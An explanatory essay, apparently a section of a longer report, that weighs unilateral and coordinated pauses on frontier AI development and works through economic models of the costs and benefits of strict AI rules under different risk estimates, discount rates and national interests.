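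*Against SURA* (Alexander, 31 October 2026) criticises "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Alexander defines SURA as the view that careful companies and countries must stop AI development even if everyone else races on, and that their employees should resign, with no plan for what happens next.

Alexander's first choice is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. The fallback, Plan C in the essay, is for the most safety-minded companies to get well ahead and then agree to pause among themselves for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. During the pause, they would use AI just short of superintelligence to do alignment research, then release their system just before a reckless rival overtook them. A company that stopped today would have no lead left when a pause mattered most.

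Three days later, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied with *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), which defends a pause that ends if nobody else joins. A company would stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It would move the staff who did that work to alignment and products, and invite other companies and governments to help define the pause better.

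The two agree on more than their titles suggest. Both would welcome a pause that spread to others, and Irving's company doesn't hold back indefinitely while others race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear, and expects reasonable calls to stop would probably help even Plan C.

Alexander and Irving disagree about who should move first. Alexander prefers to get companies to agree to stop together. Irving denies that a promise to pause if others do is necessarily easier to obtain than an unconditional pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do, whereas its managers can simply order a stop to its own training.

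Irving's plan still has this problem, because the company must later judge whether its rivals have followed. The company could make that judgment easier by announcing a date on which it will resume unless named competitors have stopped.

The earlier example shows why it matters so much that a company can resume development if its pause fails. Suppose a failed two-month pause shortens the company's lead and raises the risk from 10% to 10.5%, instead of to 15%. The pause is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 6% chance of leading to a global rule that holds. If the lost time raised the risk to 12%, the chance would have to exceed 20%. The dispute is therefore largely about how likely rivals are to follow and how much losing two months of lead would raise the risk.

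Nobody has good evidence on whether the rule or its enforcement would make things worse. One participant in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026) called a unilateral pause an irreversible move that a company can make only once and that is very unlikely to spread. Irving's version is reversible in principle, but some staff and customers might not come back, and a second pause would impress fewer people.

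The lead may also be too short to be worth protecting. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is on course to have less than a month to work on alignment at the critical point. A two-month pause now would use up more than that, but a plan that depends on solving alignment in under a month is a weak fallback.

Another weakness of Plan C is that almost any company can think of itself as the careful one. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that the plan is in practice the same as openly racing for national dominance, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys accelerate. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that a mutual pause was always the first choice, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on one.

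A government could also stop AI development first and keep the option of resuming. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. A government is better placed than a company to try this because it can stop all the developers in its country at once and tighten chip controls while it waits.

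Lifland was responding to Dario Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei has committed Anthropic to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. A developer that pauses this briefly loses very little of its lead, but its rivals have little reason to follow.

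## Do the benefits justify the cost?

The economic case for a strict rule on AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI catastrophe would cost vastly more than slower growth.
2. The rule makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. So the rule is worth having, even if it costs a great deal.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a tiny cut in risk may not be worth a huge cost. The rule pays for itself only if

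cut in the risk of catastrophe × cost of a catastrophe > cost of the rule.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost fifty years of the world's output. The rule costs 27.5% of one year's output, the earlier figure for losing half a percentage point of growth every year for ten years. To justify that cost, it has to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.275 ÷ 50, or 0.55 percentage points. That is a small reduction for someone who thinks the risk is 10%, but for someone who thinks it is 0.5%, the rule would not be worth its cost even if it removed the danger completely.

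The first premise can fail if better AI would bring more than growth. If it would also cure diseases, the rule would lead to preventable deaths as well as lost money. The second premise can fail if the rule collapses and leaves a reckless developer in the lead, or if the rule lasts but nobody makes AI safer in the meantime.

### Adding the cost to the risk of failure

In the last section's example, the risk of catastrophe was 10% with no rule, 2% if the rule held and 15% if it failed, so the rule needed a 38% chance of holding. Including the economic cost raises that figure:

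required chance of holding = (risk if it fails − risk with no rule + cost of the rule ÷ cost of a catastrophe) ÷ (risk if it fails − risk if it holds).

With a cost of 27.5%, the rule needs a (5 + 0.55) ÷ 13, or about 43%, chance of holding. If the forbidden models would have added five percentage points to annual growth, the rule costs ten times as much and needs about an 81% chance of holding.

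On most economists' forecasts, the cost matters much less than the danger that the rule will fail. A rule that was certain to hold would cut the risk by 8 percentage points and be worth up to four years of output. A rule with an even chance of holding would cut the risk by 1.5 points and be worth 75% of a year's output. That would more than cover the loss of half a point of growth a year, but not quite cover the loss of 1.5 points, which would cost 82.5% of a year's output.

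The 81% figure assumes enormous growth but only a 10% risk, and AI capable of producing that much growth would probably be more dangerous. If the risk were 20% without the rule and 25% after a failed one, the required chance of success would fall to 46%. The calculation also counts the full ten-year cost even when the rule fails, though a rule that collapsed early would cost less.

### Does delay make AI safer?

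A delay lowers the risk only if researchers can use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that has to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The model's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the model, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

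To stay under the ceiling, the company has to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If it devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

Gan proposes doing only safety research at first and then following the original development path. Compute quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can develop just as fast with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. At the lowest productivity at which the plan works, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. Customers also lose 13% of the value they would have had from five years of AI services.

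That would be well worth it, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The plan also relies on the stock of chips growing during the delay. If a coalition capped chip production to prevent a dangerous jump after a collapse, the company would have less spare compute for safety work.

### When is extra growth worth a risk of extinction?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. In the model, people should keep using it as long as

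value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction.

The right side is 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, and the left side is the first figure divided by the second. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more, so the left side rises. The answer depends on how quickly it rises.

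| Each doubling of consumption adds | Best time to use the AI | Consumption rises | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much well-being as the last doubling | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The assumption in the first row therefore justifies accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while the assumptions in the other two rows justify only a small risk. If the AI carried a 2% risk of extinction each year, the right side would be 5, and people should stop using it immediately in all three cases.

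These results don't count the benefit of longer lives. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI, and compares adoption with an economy that grows at 2% a year without it. The next table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting. The third column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

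| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the second and third rows, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify a 10% risk of extinction, but doubling the human lifespan does. People who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption, whereas an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction. The strongest economic argument against a strict rule is therefore about medicine rather than GDP.

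But Jones compares adopting the AI with never having it. A temporary rule would only delay the gains in lifespan, and Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Jones's first model also assumes no growth without the AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, includes that growth, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

People may also reasonably disagree because their circumstances differ. Someone in a very poor country gains much more from higher consumption than a rich American does, so Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble. A rule led by rich governments could impose more caution than many poorer people would choose.

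### How much would it be worth paying?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly US output of about $85,000 per person.

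How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In the main example, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

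Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did so little to reduce it that even a very high value of life couldn't justify the cost.

The same method suggests that fifty years of output is a low estimate for the cost of a catastrophe. Ten million dollars per life is about 118 years of American output per person. At that value, a rule costing 27.5% of a year's output would need to cut the risk by only 0.23 percentage points, and it would need a 40% chance of holding, rather than the 43% needed under the fifty-year estimate. A rule costing ten times as much would need a 56% chance rather than 81%.

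### Moving slowly when harm can't be undone

Adopting AI slowly can be justified even if AI will probably turn out to be safe. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In the model, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output.

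Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Industries should therefore switch to the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, the formula implies that the first industry should switch after about 18 years and the last after a little over 40.

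If growth rises to 3.8%, the first industries should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm, so faster improvement makes a lasting disaster worse. At their discount rate of 4% a year, the present value of permanent damage is about 71 times the first year's damage if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

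These delays are very long partly because the model assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so people lose almost nothing by waiting at first. AI is already useful, so they would lose more by waiting. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, a strict halt would slow the learning that makes waiting worthwhile.

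The model is therefore a better argument for gradual adoption than for a halt. Companies adopt the technology too early because they don't bear all the damage it causes, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. These measures would work well against disinformation or cyberattacks, but less well against a superintelligence that escaped from the laboratory before any industry had adopted it.

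### If future people count

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by taking longer to settle other galaxies. Even if only biological humans live there, he put the loss at more than ten trillion possible lives for each second of delay. Despite this loss, which he called "astronomical waste", Bostrom argued against developing technology as fast as possible.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just one part in 100 million. On this view, the economic cost of a strict rule hardly matters.

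One weakness of the argument as a defence of a halt is that Bostrom counted anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and a halt that never ended might do that. If there is a 1% chance that the rule would permanently prevent a great future, supporters have to add nearly one percentage point to the rule's existential risk.

A billion-year future also requires humanity to survive every later danger. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, and the gain would be the same one century at any other constant risk. The gain becomes astronomical only if the risk later falls to almost nothing, which a well-controlled superintelligence might make possible.

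A government that followed this reasoning would also have to accept enormous sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments therefore can't base policy on this reasoning. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's calculations support this, provided the spending reduces the risk.

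### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the question again but counts only people who are alive now. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy if

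(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Delaying superintelligence also means losing lives it could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million in ten years. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths from the first day, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to save as many people. The rule in the earlier example would then need a 97% chance of holding. If superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of the deaths in its first decade, the required chance would be 44%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth at first, because trials of new treatments would still take years.

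Bostrom then asks how long to wait if AI becomes safer every year. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Risk if launched now | Best delay if risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A ten-year halt is about right for someone who thinks the risk starts at 50% and falls slowly. For a starting risk of 10%, the formula gives no delay if the risk falls by 10% a year, and a delay of 1.6 years if it falls by 50% a year.

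But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. In reality, most deaths come late in life, and fewer than 1 in 100 people die each year. With the actual death rate, the best delay for a 10% risk that falls by 10% a year is between four and five years instead of none.

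Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have a system nearly ready to launch. In most versions of the model, the best course is therefore to develop AI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, so a halt today would come too early. This plan requires developers to stop at the right moment, with rivals close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

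In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, Haggstrom has more to gain from an early cure for ageing than most people, but fears dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65. Even people who care only about their own survival can want AI development to slow down if they think the danger is high and waiting would reduce it.

Most people also care about more than their own lifespan. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one person who replied agreed that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, but defended the paper's approach as one possible part of a more complex ethical view. Bostrom's two arguments are compatible because each shows what follows from a different assumption about who counts.

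### How discounting changes the answer

If a billion years of future people count fully, a ten-year delay has to cut the risk by one part in 100 million to be worthwhile. If only living people count and superintelligence would end death at once, the delay has to cut the risk by 7.6 percentage points, more than seven million times as much. Most people's views fall somewhere in between. One way to express such a view is to discount the future, giving less weight to each later year.

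Discounting the future weakens both extremes. At 3% a year, anything a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as the same thing today, so the distant future no longer dominates. A 1,400-year life also loses most of its advantage over a 40-year one. The two are worth about 33 and 18 years of life today, so the highest risk worth taking to gain the longer life falls from 97% to 44%.

If a catastrophe would permanently end a constant stream of output, the loss in years of output is 1 ÷ the discount rate. The assumed loss of fifty years of output therefore corresponds to a rate of 2%. The next table applies other rates to the same example, discounting only the loss from a catastrophe, not the ten-year cost of the rule.

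| Discount rate | Cost of a catastrophe | Required chance of holding if the rule costs 27.5% of a year's output | If it costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years of output | 49% | No chance is high enough |
| 2% | 50 years | 43% | 81% |
| 1% | 100 years | 41% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 39% | 41% |

A low discount rate makes the economic cost almost irrelevant, but the required chance of success is still at least 38%, because a rule that fails and lets a reckless developer take the lead endangers future people too. Even someone who cares enormously about future generations should therefore oppose a rule that is likely to backfire.

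If AI would extend lives, caring more about the future can also favour building it. In one of Jones's examples, AI brings unlimited consumption, and each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the last. If lifespans stay the same, cutting the discount rate from 1% to slightly below zero lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%. The example keeps the birth rate the same, so fewer deaths also make the population grow permanently faster.

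### One country's answer can differ from the world's

A rule that benefits the world may still be a bad deal for a country whose cooperation is essential. A government that cares only about its own citizens will compare what the rule costs them with what a catastrophe would cost them. If both costs are the same share of the country's output as they are of the world's, the government will reach the same answer as it would for the whole world. But the costs would fall unevenly, and a country that hopes to build superintelligence first would also give up the benefits of doing so.

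Suppose that under the rule, a country with frontier companies would lose three times as large a share of its output as the average country. It also thinks that racing would give it a 60% chance of winning a prize worth five years of its output and a 40% chance of losing as much to a rival. Its expected gain from racing is one year of output. For the world, the winner's gain and the loser's loss roughly cancel out.

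| Whose calculation | Cost of the rule, as a share of its own yearly output | Required chance of holding |
|---|---|---|
| A country with little AI industry | 5.5% | 39% |
| The world | 27.5% | 43% |
| A country with frontier companies | 82.5% | 51% |
| The same country, if it expects to win the race | 182.5% | 67% |

If the rule has a 45% chance of holding, it is worthwhile for the world but not for the country with frontier companies. For a country with the same industry that expected to lose the race, the rule would be worthwhile with only a 36% chance of holding, as long as it ended the race instead of postponing it. Two rivals that both expected to win would both refuse the rule, though at least one of them must be wrong about winning.

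The people making the decision may weigh the benefits and costs differently. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An elderly leader who hopes AI will cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry that a young citizen doesn't share. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that voters and governments usually care little about people in the distant future, or even people in other countries today.

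The countries that gain from the rule could pay the countries that lose. If the rule has a 45% chance of holding, it is worth 42.5% of a year's output to each country before costs. After costs, the country with frontier companies would still lose 40% of a year's output. If that country produces a quarter of the world's output, compensating it would take about 10% of the world's yearly output, or roughly $12 trillion. The other countries' gains would be more than twice that, but governments have never paid one another anywhere near that much to join a treaty.
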